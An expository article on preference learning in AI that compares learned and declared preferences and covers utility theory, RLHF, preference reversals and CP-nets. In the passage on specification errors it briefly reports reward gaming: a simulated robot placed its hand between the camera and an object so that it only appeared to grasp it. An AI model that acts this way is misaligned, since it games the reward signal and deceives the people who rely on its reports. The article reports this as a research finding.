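# Preference learning in AI and how it complements declared preferences and utility theory

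## What a preference model is, and the three fields that study it

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that builds models of what people prefer from their ratings, comparisons and choices. Online shops use such models to decide which products to show a customer. AI companies use them to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a program learns to predict which answer they will like better. In the broad sense, a *preference model* is any representation, whether made of rules or numbers, from which one can work out how two things compare.

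Before machine learning researchers took up the subject, economists had long represented preferences by numbers, and researchers in artificial intelligence had developed formal languages for expressing them as statements. Researchers in all three fields work with roughly the same mathematical object, but they use it for different purposes.

### Alternatives, relations and numbers

*Alternatives* are the things a person compares, such as trips, documents or a chatbot's answers. They usually have *attributes*, features that each take one of a fixed set of values. Suppose a traveller is choosing among trips with three attributes of two values each: train or plane, morning or evening, and cheap or expensive. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 alternatives and 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, few enough to check by hand. Real cases are much bigger. In their 2008 tutorial *Preference Handling*, Brafman and Domshlak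 give the example of ranking hundreds of digital cameras from an online shop, each with a long list of features.

A *preference relation* is the set of pairs in which one alternative is at least as good as another. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". Then, for two different trips x and y:

- The traveller *strictly prefers* x to y (x ≻ y) if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.
- The traveller is *indifferent* between them (x ∼ y) if both hold.
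- The trips are *incomparable* if neither holds.

Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because neither yields a winner, and some notations combine them. Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014), in *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence*, give them separate symbols. A traveller who is indifferent between a train and a flight has compared them and found them equal. If the two are incomparable, the traveller neither prefers one nor considers them equal, for reasons that can vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps in a preference relation that a little reflection would close in only one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing will close, as when someone has to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. A relation with no gaps is *complete*.

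The other property that matters is *transitivity*, which means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Real people violate it. Suppose a thousand cups of coffee are lined up, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet may clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

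The usual defence of transitivity is that cyclic preferences can cost a person money. The same encyclopedia entry describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. She enters a shop with A, trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and leaves with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument also assumes that some non-zero payment is always worth making for the next swap, however much she has already paid. Under that assumption, it supports transitivity as a standard for rational preferences, but it is much weaker evidence that people's actual preferences are transitive.

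A *utility function* assigns a number u(x) to every alternative so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Suppose the traveller gives a trip 4 points for being cheap, 2 for being by train and 1 for leaving in the morning. The scores run from 0 for the expensive evening flight to 7 for the cheap morning train, with no ties, so eight numbers determine the traveller's preference in all 28 pairs. For example, the cheap evening flight beats the expensive morning train by 4 to 3. Squaring every score would not change the ranking. If only the order of the numbers has meaning, economists call the utility *ordinal*. If ratios of differences also have meaning, so that going from expensive to cheap matters twice as much to the traveller as going from plane to train, the utility is *cardinal*.

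A rule without numbers can describe the same ranking. It compares prices first, the means of transport only if the prices tie, and the time of day only if those tie as well. This is a *lexicographic order*, the way dictionaries sort words. The points and the rule are two preference models of the same preference relation.

### The economists' question

Economists and decision theorists ask which numbers, if any, can represent a consistent person's choices. Their nineteenth-century predecessors assumed that people pursue pleasure and prefer whatever yields more of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, and argued that social scientists should therefore study only how people rank their options. Preference became the basic concept, and utility a numerical representation of it. Frank Ramsey in the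 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, brought back cardinal utility by deriving it from preferences among lotteries.

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not fully adopt his proposal, and philosophers still argue over whether the economists' concept of preference is the everyday mental one. The dispute matters for machines that have only behavioural data, because somebody has to decide what a choice such as a click or a purchase reveals about a person's mind.

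A preference relation has an ordinal utility function only if it is complete and transitive. Anyone who starts from a utility function therefore assumes, before observing any travellers, that they can compare every pair of trips and that their preferences contain no cycles.

### From goals to preferences

Researchers in knowledge representation, the part of AI concerned with writing down what a program should know, start from what people say. People talk about their wishes in general terms, and these researchers study how to write such statements compactly and reason with them. Doyle and Thomason (1999), in *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory*, imagine a man who tells a financial planner, "I want to retire at age 60." The remark leaves out most of what he cares about, including his worries about his health, and traditional decision theory cannot formally express it as a goal. A good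 adviser would use the remark in planning but also be willing to challenge it.

Early AI planning programs were given a goal, which was a condition to achieve, and searched for a sequence of actions that achieved it. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, explain that a goal only divides possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so it gives no reason to choose between two plans that both succeed and no guidance when every plan fails. In their example, a hungry monkey's goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are, and whether it slipped on a peel along the way, and some of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than having no bananas.

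Brafman and Domshlak add that people searching a large catalogue do not know what is in it, so they either ask for something that does not exist and get nothing, or ask for too little and get something much worse than what was available. Users can revise their goal step by step, but this is tedious when the catalogue is enormous and impossible when they must fix the goal in advance, as with a robot on Mars.

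The remedy was to treat a wish as a relaxed constraint, one that a solution may violate to some degree if necessary. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier describe preferences this way in *Preference Learning* (2010). Wellman and Doyle had already defined goals precisely along these lines. On their definition, a condition is a goal if any outcome that meets it is at least as good as the outcome that fails it but is otherwise identical. Without this *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") qualification, the goal of travelling by train would absurdly imply that any train trip is at least as good as any plane trip.

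It also limits what goals can decide. Suppose the traveller's goals are to travel cheaply, by train and in the morning. One trip is then at least as good as another if it meets every goal that the other meets. Among the eight possible trips, this rule decides 19 of the 28 pairs and leaves nine undecided. It can't rank the cheap evening flight against the expensive morning train, for example, because each meets a goal that the other misses. The points in the earlier example made such pairs comparable by giving each goal a value, and Wellman and Doyle acknowledge that anyone who wants a unique choice in every case must add information of this kind.

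Whether something counts as a goal can also depend on how one divides up the world. Wellman and Doyle consider a person who likes wearing a raincoat in the rain and dislikes it otherwise. All else being equal, neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal. One can fix this by making the goal conditional on rain, or by finding the deeper goal of staying dry.

Brafman and Domshlak describe work in this tradition in general terms. The *model* is an ordering of the alternatives. Nobody can write out the ordering of a large set, so the user needs a *language* of convenient statements, and the designer needs an *interpretation* that turns a set of statements into an ordering. Algorithms then answer *queries* about the ordering, such as "which trip is best?" or "is this trip better than that one?" The choice of language matters because statements that are easy to make may produce an ordering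 that is hard to compute with or that leaves many pairs of alternatives unranked.

### Learning preferences from examples

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier present these qualitative, symbolic methods as a complement to economic decision theory. They also point out that, even with better notation, somebody still has to supply the preferences. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, call this a knowledge acquisition bottleneck, an old complaint about AI systems that depend on people writing knowledge down by hand. Their answer is preference learning, which looks for the model that best predicts a person's preferences from data. The data may be ratings and comparisons the person has stated or preferences that the person's behaviour reveals.

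Success then means accuracy on new cases, usually averaged over a whole population. This assumes that people already have preferences for a model to match. Hüllermeier and Słowiński contrast preference learning with multiple criteria decision aiding, a tradition in operations research in which an analyst works with one decision maker, or a small group, who are assumed to form their preferences during the conversation. The difference matters in practice because a traveller who has never thought about evening flights will probably still answer a question about them, and a learning program will record the answer as a preference the traveller already had.

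Learning from comparisons is older than the name "preference learning". In 1989, Gerald Tesauro of IBM used comparisons to teach neural networks backgammon in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*. His earlier networks had learned to give each move a score. An expert had to score many moves for them, including bad ones, because a network that never sees bad moves tends to rate everything highly. Experts do not naturally think in scores, and it is far easier to record the move an expert chooses as better than the other legal ones. So Tesauro fed the network two board positions and trained it to output 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was.

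The network might have preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, but Tesauro designed it to rule out such cycles. He built it from two mirror-image halves, each of which reduces one position to a single number, and made the output depend on those two numbers. Because the numbers put all positions in order, the comparisons cannot form a cycle. A network trained only on comparisons therefore contained a utility function for backgammon positions.

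On the largest and hardest class of test positions, agreement with the expert's move rose from 58 to 65 percent, while the number of adjustable weights fell from 8,000 to about 300. The share of games won against the commercial program Gammontool rose from 59 to 64 percent. In one of the special endgame categories, however, agreement fell from 56 to 54 percent. The expert was Tesauro himself, who had played both sides of 400 games, so the tests measure agreement with a single player. The new networks also received a simpler encoding of the board, which makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from training on comparisons.

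The field acquired its name in the following decade. In a short article from about 2005, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier already listed workshops at five conferences since 2002, though they described preference learning as still in its beginning. In their 2010 volume, they tried to settle the terminology. Their encyclopedia entry (2010) defines the task as learning to predict an order relation on a collection of objects from examples in which that order is at least partly known. Researchers working on representation were organising too. Pigozzi and colleagues list a journal issue and a research seminar in 2004, annual workshops that grew out of the seminar, and another seminar in 2014, on preference learning. *Preferences in AI* (2011), the editorial of another journal issue, surveys representation, reasoning and learning together.

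Chatbots then brought the subject to a much wider public. In the second part of their survey, Hüllermeier and Słowiński trace the method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback to work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017. A program learns a utility function, here called a *reward model*, from people's comparisons, and a second learning process adjusts the AI system to score well on it. This method raises the economists' questions again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the procedure as a problem of eliciting preferences, combining them across people and giving people a reason to answer truthfully. It treats whose preferences the system follows as the central welfare question.

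### Three ranking tasks

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier sort the field's problems by what the program receives and what it has to put in order.

In *label ranking*, the alternatives stay the same and the situation changes. For example, a program might rank a restaurant's four wines for a given meal and time of day. The program gets attributes of the situation, but only names, or labels, for the wines. The training data consist of past situations, each with some comparisons, such as a preference for the Malbec over the Chardonnay. Ordinary classification is a special case in which the data give only the top label for each situation. A simple measure of error is the number of pairs that the predicted ranking puts in the wrong order.

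In *object ranking*, by contrast, the situation is fixed, and the alternatives vary and have attributes of their own. Search engines are the standard example. The program learns from comparisons between web pages, using their features, and must then rank new pages. Comparisons are easy to collect here, because one can assume that a user who clicked on a result preferred it to nearby results that she skipped. Since hardly anybody reads past the first ten results, researchers often use measures that give more weight to mistakes near the top. Ranking the eight trips by their price, transport and time is also object ranking.

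*Instance ranking* differs from object ranking mainly in that the program learns from grades. For example, a conference has sorted past submissions into reject, weak reject, weak accept and accept, and the program must order new submissions so that the better ones come first. It doesn't have to predict their grades, but it makes an error each time it ranks a paper with a lower grade above one with a higher grade. When there are only two grades, the usual score is the chance that a randomly chosen good paper ranks above a randomly chosen bad one.

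### Scores or pairwise verdicts

The same two approaches apply to all of these tasks, and they come from the choice between utility functions and preference relations.

In the first approach, the program learns a utility function and ranks the options by it. Learning from scores is ordinary regression. When the data contain comparisons, each one becomes a constraint. For example, if the traveller took the cheap evening flight over the expensive morning train, the function should give the flight the higher number. The program looks for a function that satisfies as many constraints as possible. In statistical versions such as the Bradley–Terry model, it looks for one that makes the observed choices likely. Tesauro's network uses this first approach. The program always produces a consistent ranking, even if the person's preferences are inconsistent.

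The alternative is to learn the preference relation itself. A classifier takes two alternatives x and y and returns h(x, y), its degree of confidence that x is better. Training is simpler because each comparison can serve directly as an example. However, h(x, y) and h(y, x) may be inconsistent. One can fix this by using the difference h(x, y) − h(y, x), which changes sign when x and y are swapped. Transitivity has no comparably easy fix. For the trips, the program makes 28 separate judgements, which may contain cycles.

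If the application needs a ranking, the program must then derive one from the pairwise judgements. Finding the order that contradicts the fewest judgements is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. In practice, people often use voting, where each alternative receives the sum of its confidence values against all the others and the program sorts by the totals. Social choice theorists call this the Borda count. It generally works well, and in label ranking it minimises the expected squared error in the predicted positions if the classifiers produce unbiased probabilities. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with full confidence, all three finish with one point and there is no winner.

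Hüllermeier and Słowiński note that this looseness can be an advantage. Unlike a utility function, a relation can express that two trips are incomparable or that someone's preferences are circular. The better approach seems to depend on whether the application needs a ranking or an accurate description of the person's preferences.

With either approach, the program can also assume in advance that the preferences have a particular form. The eight trips have 8! = 40,320 possible rankings without ties. Only 48 of them are lexicographic, since there are six ways to order the attributes by importance and eight ways to choose the better value of each. A program that assumes a lexicographic order therefore has far less to learn, and the difference grows quickly with the number of attributes. With four two-valued attributes, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier count 384 lexicographic rankings among some 20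 trillion. They also warn that the assumption will rarely hold. Someone who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish violates it, because the better colour depends on the dish. CP-nets, a graphical notation for conditional preferences, can represent this dependence.

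## When to declare preferences and when to learn them

A designer who needs a preference model can ask someone to write it down or have a program infer it from data. The main reason to learn a model is that people find it hard to write one, and the main reason to declare it is what a written model can do.

### What people find hard to write down

People's ignorance of the options is only a weak argument for learning their preferences instead of having them declare them. People who do not know what a catalogue contains cannot set sensible goals for it, whereas a program that has learned their tastes can rank whatever is in stock. But a declared ordering such as "the cheaper the better" also picks out the best available item, and people can state it without knowing the stock.

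The number of alternatives raises a similar problem. Ten two-valued attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 alternatives and 523,776 pairs. At four seconds a pair, a person would need about 580 hours to compare them all. If the answers are transitive, an efficient sorting method needs only about 9,000 comparisons, but that still takes ten hours. Every further two-valued attribute doubles the number of alternatives, so the model has to be compact. A points system needs only one number per attribute, and a designer could ask the user for those ten numbers.

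Most users would struggle to state the weights in a weighted sum. Hüllermeier and Słowiński point out that these weights are exchange rates. A traveller who weighs price against travel time has to say how many euros an hour is worth to her, and the rate must be the same for the first hour saved as for the tenth. As a sign of the difficulty, they note that by 1967 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn could list 24 methods for estimating additive utilities. They also cite psychological research in which people were more confident making decisions than explaining them. In that case, it is easier to collect users' decisions and have a program work out the weights.

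The effort also grows with the number of users because, as Brafman and Domshlak note, each new user or new set of alternatives needs its own model. An online shop can't interview a million customers, and most of them would spend very little time on questions. With *collaborative filtering*, which Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier count as a form of preference learning, a program can instead estimate one customer's preferences from those of other customers. For example, a traveller who has booked two trips may resemble thousands of people who have booked twenty, so the program can use their bookings to estimate her preferences. A written statement of her tastes would help with other travellers only if somebody gathered many such statements and learned from them.

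### Goals that people recognise but cannot describe

Some goals are hard to describe even for an expert with plenty of time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Somebody must therefore define the reward in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to do that for scrambling an egg. A person can sometimes demonstrate the task instead, but not when the robot has many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Even then, people can tell which of two attempts looks better.

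Christiano and colleagues built a system around that ability, with three processes running at once. In the first, a neural network controlled a simulated robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the network to increase the reward predicted by a reward model. In the second, the system picked pairs of video clips of the robot's attempts, each one or two seconds long, and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. In the third, the reward model learned from these answers to predict which clip the person would prefer. As the robot improved, people compared increasingly good attempts.

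In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour to make. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours in that time. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but found the backflip it produced much less elegant. They compared only one learned function with one written function, and they had made both and supplied the feedback themselves.

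Other tasks had a known reward or score, which the researchers hid from the program and used to check the result. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat training on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level. The timing of the feedback also mattered. In tests with simulated judges who compared clips only at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

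The experiment mainly showed that human feedback could be cheap enough to be practical. People judged less than 1 percent of what the program did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe how others applied the method to language by treating a text-generating model as the thing to train and pieces of text as its actions. This became part of the training of ChatGPT. More recently, developers have partly returned to declared criteria. *RubricHub* (2026) traces the shift from human comparisons to rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and then to *rubrics*, written lists of criteria for tasks without a checkable answer.

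The backflip is no longer a good example of a goal that can't be described. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a short description of the task and of the simulated environment, and GPT-4 wrote a reward function as a readable program. Hopper, trained on that function without any preference data, succeeded in all 100 test runs, which the researchers judged by watching the videos. Recognition was still useful, because people often notice what they left out of a description only when they see it followed. When the researchers asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, the instruction didn't specify which way up it should lie. A person saw from the video that it had ended up the wrong way up, added a sentence, and got the intended behaviour after retraining.

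### What a written statement can do

Declared preferences need no training data. A new travel service has no bookings to learn from, but it can apply a customer's stated rule to her first search.

A general statement also settles many pairs at once, including pairs of trips nobody has ever taken. With ten two-valued attributes, one comparison settles one pair of trips. The statement "all else being equal, I prefer a cheap trip to an expensive one" settles 512 pairs, one for every combination of the other nine attributes. If the traveller adds that price matters more than everything else put together, she has settled 262,144 pairs, just over half of the total.

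A learned model can also rank trips that are missing from its data, but how well it does so depends on whether the patterns in the data still hold for those trips. A chatbot's reward model would be useless if it couldn't score answers it had never seen, so Xie and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that neural reward models cannot generalise beyond the domains they come from. Still, a model may rank badly when a case differs a lot from its training data, and its output may not show that this has happened.

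Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier mention the flexible treatment of exceptions as another attraction of stating preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers morning departures except after a night shift, and only two of her hundred recorded trips followed one. She can state the exception in half a sentence, but a learning program has only 98 morning departures and two evening ones to learn from. Since preference learning methods are designed for noisy data and avoid fitting every irregularity, the program may well treat the two evening departures as mistakes, particularly if nobody recorded the night shifts.

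Finally, people can read a written model, dispute it and change it. If a company's travel rules always put price before arrival time, an employee who keeps missing meetings can point to the rule responsible, and her manager can edit it. A neural network has no such rule. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the same reasons for the turn to rubrics in training chatbots: a single learned score does not show why an answer did well, while separate criteria do, and developers can adjust them one by one. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics make training depend strongly on the quality of the language model that applies them. Anyone can read the criterion "be polite", but what counts as polite depends on that model, which is as opaque as a single learned score.

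An error in a general statement can affect many cases, so a wrong rule about price can misplace hundreds of pairs, while a wrong comparison misplaces only one. Small errors in a written objective also grow when a program optimises hard for it. Christiano and colleagues warn that a simple reward function that roughly captures the intended behaviour will often produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. DeepMind (2017), whose researchers worked on the project with OpenAI's, gave this danger as a reason for not making people specify the goal in advance. A learned reward can go wrong in the same way. OpenAI reported a simulated robot that learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

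### Helping people to form preferences

Both cases so far assume that the person already has a preference, which she can write down or a program can infer. In multiple criteria decision aiding, the analyst instead expects the decision maker to form her preferences as they work together.

As Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe the process, the participants first agree on criteria, which should cover everything that matters without overlapping. The criteria depend on who is deciding, so parents choosing a holiday with young children need different ones from a couple without children, even if both choose from the same brochure. An alternative drops out if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. As with the traveller's three goals, that usually leaves many alternatives incomparable, so the analyst asks for more information about the decision maker's preferences, builds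 a model from it and derives a recommendation. If the decision maker doesn't accept it, she and the analyst repeat the process.

The decision maker can provide the information through examples. In UTA, a method from 1982, she compares a few alternatives that she knows well. A computer then looks for a utility function, a sum of one term per criterion, that reproduces her comparisons as closely as possible. Often several functions fit equally well but rank the remaining alternatives differently, so analysts are advised to try different functions that fit her answers and check whether the recommendation changes.

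This looks like preference learning, and the mathematics can be the same, but the two fields define success differently. In preference learning, researchers set aside part of the data and measure how well the model predicts it. An analyst has no comparable data to set aside, because the decision maker may change her mind as she thinks, and the process is meant to encourage that. It ends when she accepts a recommendation or decides that she was asking the wrong question. Hüllermeier and Słowiński concede that her satisfaction is hard to measure. They also reject comparing the two fields experimentally, because there is no objective truth that both are trying to reach. That seems right, but it leaves decision aiding with a weak check on quality, because a persuasive analyst could get a decision maker to accept a poor recommendation.

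The fields also treat contradictions differently. If a traveller prefers the train on Monday and the plane on Tuesday, a learning program will usually treat the difference as noise. An analyst can show her both answers and ask what changed.

### Answers that depend on the question

Some contradictions are systematic rather than noise. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

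In the first experiment, 173 male students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose the one they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73 percent) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern, because students reported equally strong preferences for the safe bet whether or not their prices later contradicted the choice.

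These bets were imaginary, so the two psychologists repeated the study with real money in a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game for 44 players. Among the bets with a positive average payoff, players chose the safe bet 229 times, then priced the long shot higher in 185 of those cases (81 percent) (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). After choosing the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher in only 25 of 255 cases.

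Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that a person who has to name a price starts from the amount she could win and doesn't adjust it far enough downwards. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) also attributed the reversals mainly to the overpricing of long shots rather than to circular preferences. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) inferred each bet's value to people from their repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money. The reversals largely disappeared under this measure, but they were common again when the same people stated prices directly. People's choices were fairly consistent with each other, as were their prices, but the prices did not match the values inferred from the choices.

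This means that a program trained on the prices a person gives will learn a different utility function from one trained on her choices, though each may predict new data of its own kind very well. More data won't reconcile them, because the disagreement is systematic. A designer should at least collect the kind of response the system will have to predict. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons partly because people gave them more consistently than scores. That is a sensible reason, but consistent answers can still depend on how the question is asked.

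Declared preferences have the same problem, since a declaration is also an answer to a question. Stating a weight, like naming a price, means putting a number on something, so weights may be distorted in similar ways, though these experiments did not test them. An analyst can show the decision maker that her price and her choice conflict and let her resolve the conflict, but how the analyst presents it may affect the outcome. None of this shows that all preferences are formed during questioning. Someone with a peanut allergy will avoid peanuts however the question is asked, and Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their pairs to provoke reversals.

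### Choosing an approach

Brafman and Domshlak roughly divide the uses of preference models into three settings. Lay users of online services won't take training or answer many questions. People who configure a system they care about will make more effort and can use a somewhat technical language. Complex decisions may justify a professional analyst. In any of these settings, the choice between learning preferences and declaring them depends partly on five circumstances.

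| Circumstance | Favours learning | Favours declaring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Errors are cheap and easy to reverse | A single error can do serious harm |
| Data | Many recent judgements or choices | Few records, or records of decisions that nobody wants to repeat |
| Users | Many people with different tastes | One person or a small group |
| Justification | Nobody asks for reasons | The people affected can demand reasons |
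| Stability of tastes | Tastes drift while new data keep arriving | Tastes hold steady, or change suddenly for a reason someone can state |

Two examples explain the last row. A listener whose taste in music shifts over several years could hardly write down each change, but a program can track the changes from what she plays. A traveller who breaks her leg can simply say that she now needs a seat with extra legroom, whereas a program that isn't told would have to learn this from her next few bookings.

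A music-streaming service should learn almost all preferences rather than ask listeners to declare them. Its millions of listeners produce new data with every song they play or skip. A poor recommendation wastes a few seconds, and hardly anyone demands a justification for it. But a parent who wants no explicit lyrics on a child's account should be able to say so, and the service should treat this as a rule, not as more evidence about the child's taste.

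A hospital committee that decides which patients receive a scarce operation first is in nearly the opposite position. Errors can be fatal, the committee is small, and patients may reasonably ask why others went first. Its past decisions could serve as training data, but Hüllermeier and Słowiński warn that such data can carry the decision-makers' biases. They add that a model with the best average performance may achieve it at the expense of a minority. The committee should therefore write its criteria down. If its members do not yet know how to weigh urgency against expected benefit, decision aiding was developed for that situation.

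Learning can still supply some of the facts. A program can learn to diagnose a disease from cases with known answers, because whether a patient has the disease does not depend on what the doctors conclude. No records contain that kind of correct answer about how much an extra year of life should count against a longer wait.

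## Declaring preferences as conditional rules

Suppose the traveller writes down her preferences. She wants a low price, prefers the train to flying, and likes to leave in the morning if she takes the train but in the evening if she flies. A program can use these four statements only if someone has specified which trips each one compares and how the statements combine.

### From statements to an ordering

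The usual choice is to read each statement ceteris paribus, with all else equal. "Train over plane" then ranks the cheap morning train above the cheap morning flight, but it doesn't directly compare the train with a flight at another time or price. The statement also presupposes that she prefers the train at every price and time of day. Decision theorists call this *preferential independence*, and it can hold in one direction only. Brafman and Domshlak describe a car buyer who prefers a lower price for any given brand, but whose preferred brand depends on the price. The buyer likes Toyotas better among cheap cars and BMWs better among expensive ones.

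A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, records such dependencies. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) defines it as a directed graph with one node for each attribute. Arrows lead to each attribute from its *parents*, the attributes on which its preferred value depends. Each node has a table with one row for every combination of its parents' values, and each row ranks the attribute's own values. The traveller's network has a single arrow, from transport to time.

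| Attribute | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Price | none | cheap ≻ expensive |
| Transport | none | train ≻ plane |
| Time | transport | by train: morning ≻ evening |
| | | by plane: evening ≻ morning |

A *swap* is a pair of trips that differ in exactly one attribute, and every swap falls under exactly one row of these tables. Going from the better trip of a swap to the worse one is a *worsening flip*, and the reverse is an *improving flip*. One trip is better than another if a sequence of worsening flips leads from the first to the second.

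The eight trips form 12 swaps. The price rule decides four of them, the transport rule another four, and each of the two rules about time decides two. The other 16 pairs differ in two or three attributes, and only a sequence of flips can settle them. At any given price, the rules put the four possible journeys in a complete order:

morning train ≻ evening train ≻ evening flight ≻ morning flight

One trip therefore beats another if it is at least as good in both price and journey and better in one of them. This decides 22 of the 28 pairs. In each of the remaining six, a lower price stands against a better journey:

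- the cheap evening train against the expensive morning train
- the cheap evening flight against the expensive train, morning or evening
- the cheap morning flight against the expensive morning train, evening train or evening flight

The three unconditional goals in the earlier example left nine pairs unranked, including the evening train and the morning flight. Under the conditional rules, the evening flight ranks between these two. It is worse than the evening train because it is a flight, and better than the morning flight because evening is the preferred time for a flight. This ranks three more pairs.

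The rules also rank an evening train above an evening flight, which the traveller may not have noticed. The train is her preferred transport, but evening is the wrong time for a train and the right time for a flight. Boutilier and colleagues point out that in every CP-net, violating the preference for a parent is worse than violating the preference for an attribute that depends on it. Nobody has to declare that transport matters more than time, since this follows from reading "train over plane" as a claim about every time of day. A traveller who was thinking only of well-timed trips when she said it might disagree with the ranking.

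One can also describe the network by the complete rankings that obey its rules. Of the 40,320 possible rankings of the eight trips, 14 obey all four rules, and the 14 all agree on exactly the 22 decided pairs. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the two descriptions always match if the network is *acyclic*, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to where it began. They also prove that the rules of an acyclic network never contradict one another, by building a ranking that obeys them all. They pick an attribute without parents, place every alternative with its best value above all the others, and repeat the procedure within each group. Starting with price puts all four cheap trips above all four expensive ones, and starting with transport puts every train above every flight. Both rankings obey the traveller's rules, and they disagree only about pairs that she left open.

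### Finding the best alternative

In an acyclic network, a program can find the best alternative with work that grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. It sets parents before the attributes that depend on them, and gives each attribute its preferred value given the values already chosen. For the traveller, it picks cheap, then train, then morning. The result is the best trip because, starting from any trip, each step either improves it or leaves it unchanged, and the steps always end at the same trip.

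The procedure also works when some values are fixed. If the railway is on strike, the program sets transport to plane and chooses the rest as before, which gives the cheap evening flight. Boutilier and colleagues describe using this method to display medical records. A physician specifies in a CP-net how each part of a record should appear, depending on what else is on the screen. In their example, the CT scan is hidden at first and an X-ray appears with its regions marked. When a reader zooms in on part of the scan, the program recomputes the best display, which shows the plain X-ray and a summary of the notes.

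Other restrictions are harder to handle. Suppose the cheap morning train has sold out and everything else is available. No remaining option beats either the cheap evening train or the expensive morning train, so there is no single best trip. The program can offer both, but it may have to search a large part of the possible combinations to find every unbeaten option.

### Comparing two alternatives

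Researchers call the question "is this alternative better than that one?" a *dominance query*. To answer yes, a program must find a sequence of improving flips from the worse alternative to the better one, and it can easily choose a wrong flip along the way. Suppose it has to find out whether the expensive evening train is better than the expensive morning flight. If it first changes the plane to a train, it gets the morning train and can't go on to the evening one, because moving a train to the evening makes the trip worse. It has to change the time while the trip is still a flight, and then change the flight to a train. With three attributes the program can try every sequence, but with forty there may be far too many dead ends.

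The difficulty of the search depends on the shape of the graph. If every attribute has at most one parent, as in the traveller's network, Boutilier and colleagues have a method that never needs to backtrack. It starts from the supposedly worse alternative and works upwards from the attributes on which nothing else depends. It sets aside those that already have their target value, then flips an attribute that can be improved while nothing below it can. In the example, it would change the time before the transport and avoid the dead end. The number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of attributes. Some comparisons need that many flips because an attribute may have to change back and forth to permit changes further down.

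Graphs in which attributes have several parents can still be manageable. In a *polytree*, at most one route connects any two attributes, even ignoring the direction of the arrows. Dominance queries then take polynomial time if the number of parents is limited. If the limit of one route applies only to routes that follow the arrows, the problem is NP-complete, so a sequence of flips is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The problem is at least as hard for acyclic networks in general, and Boutilier and colleagues left open whether it is harder. If attributes can have any number of parents, even the shortest sequence may be exponentially long.

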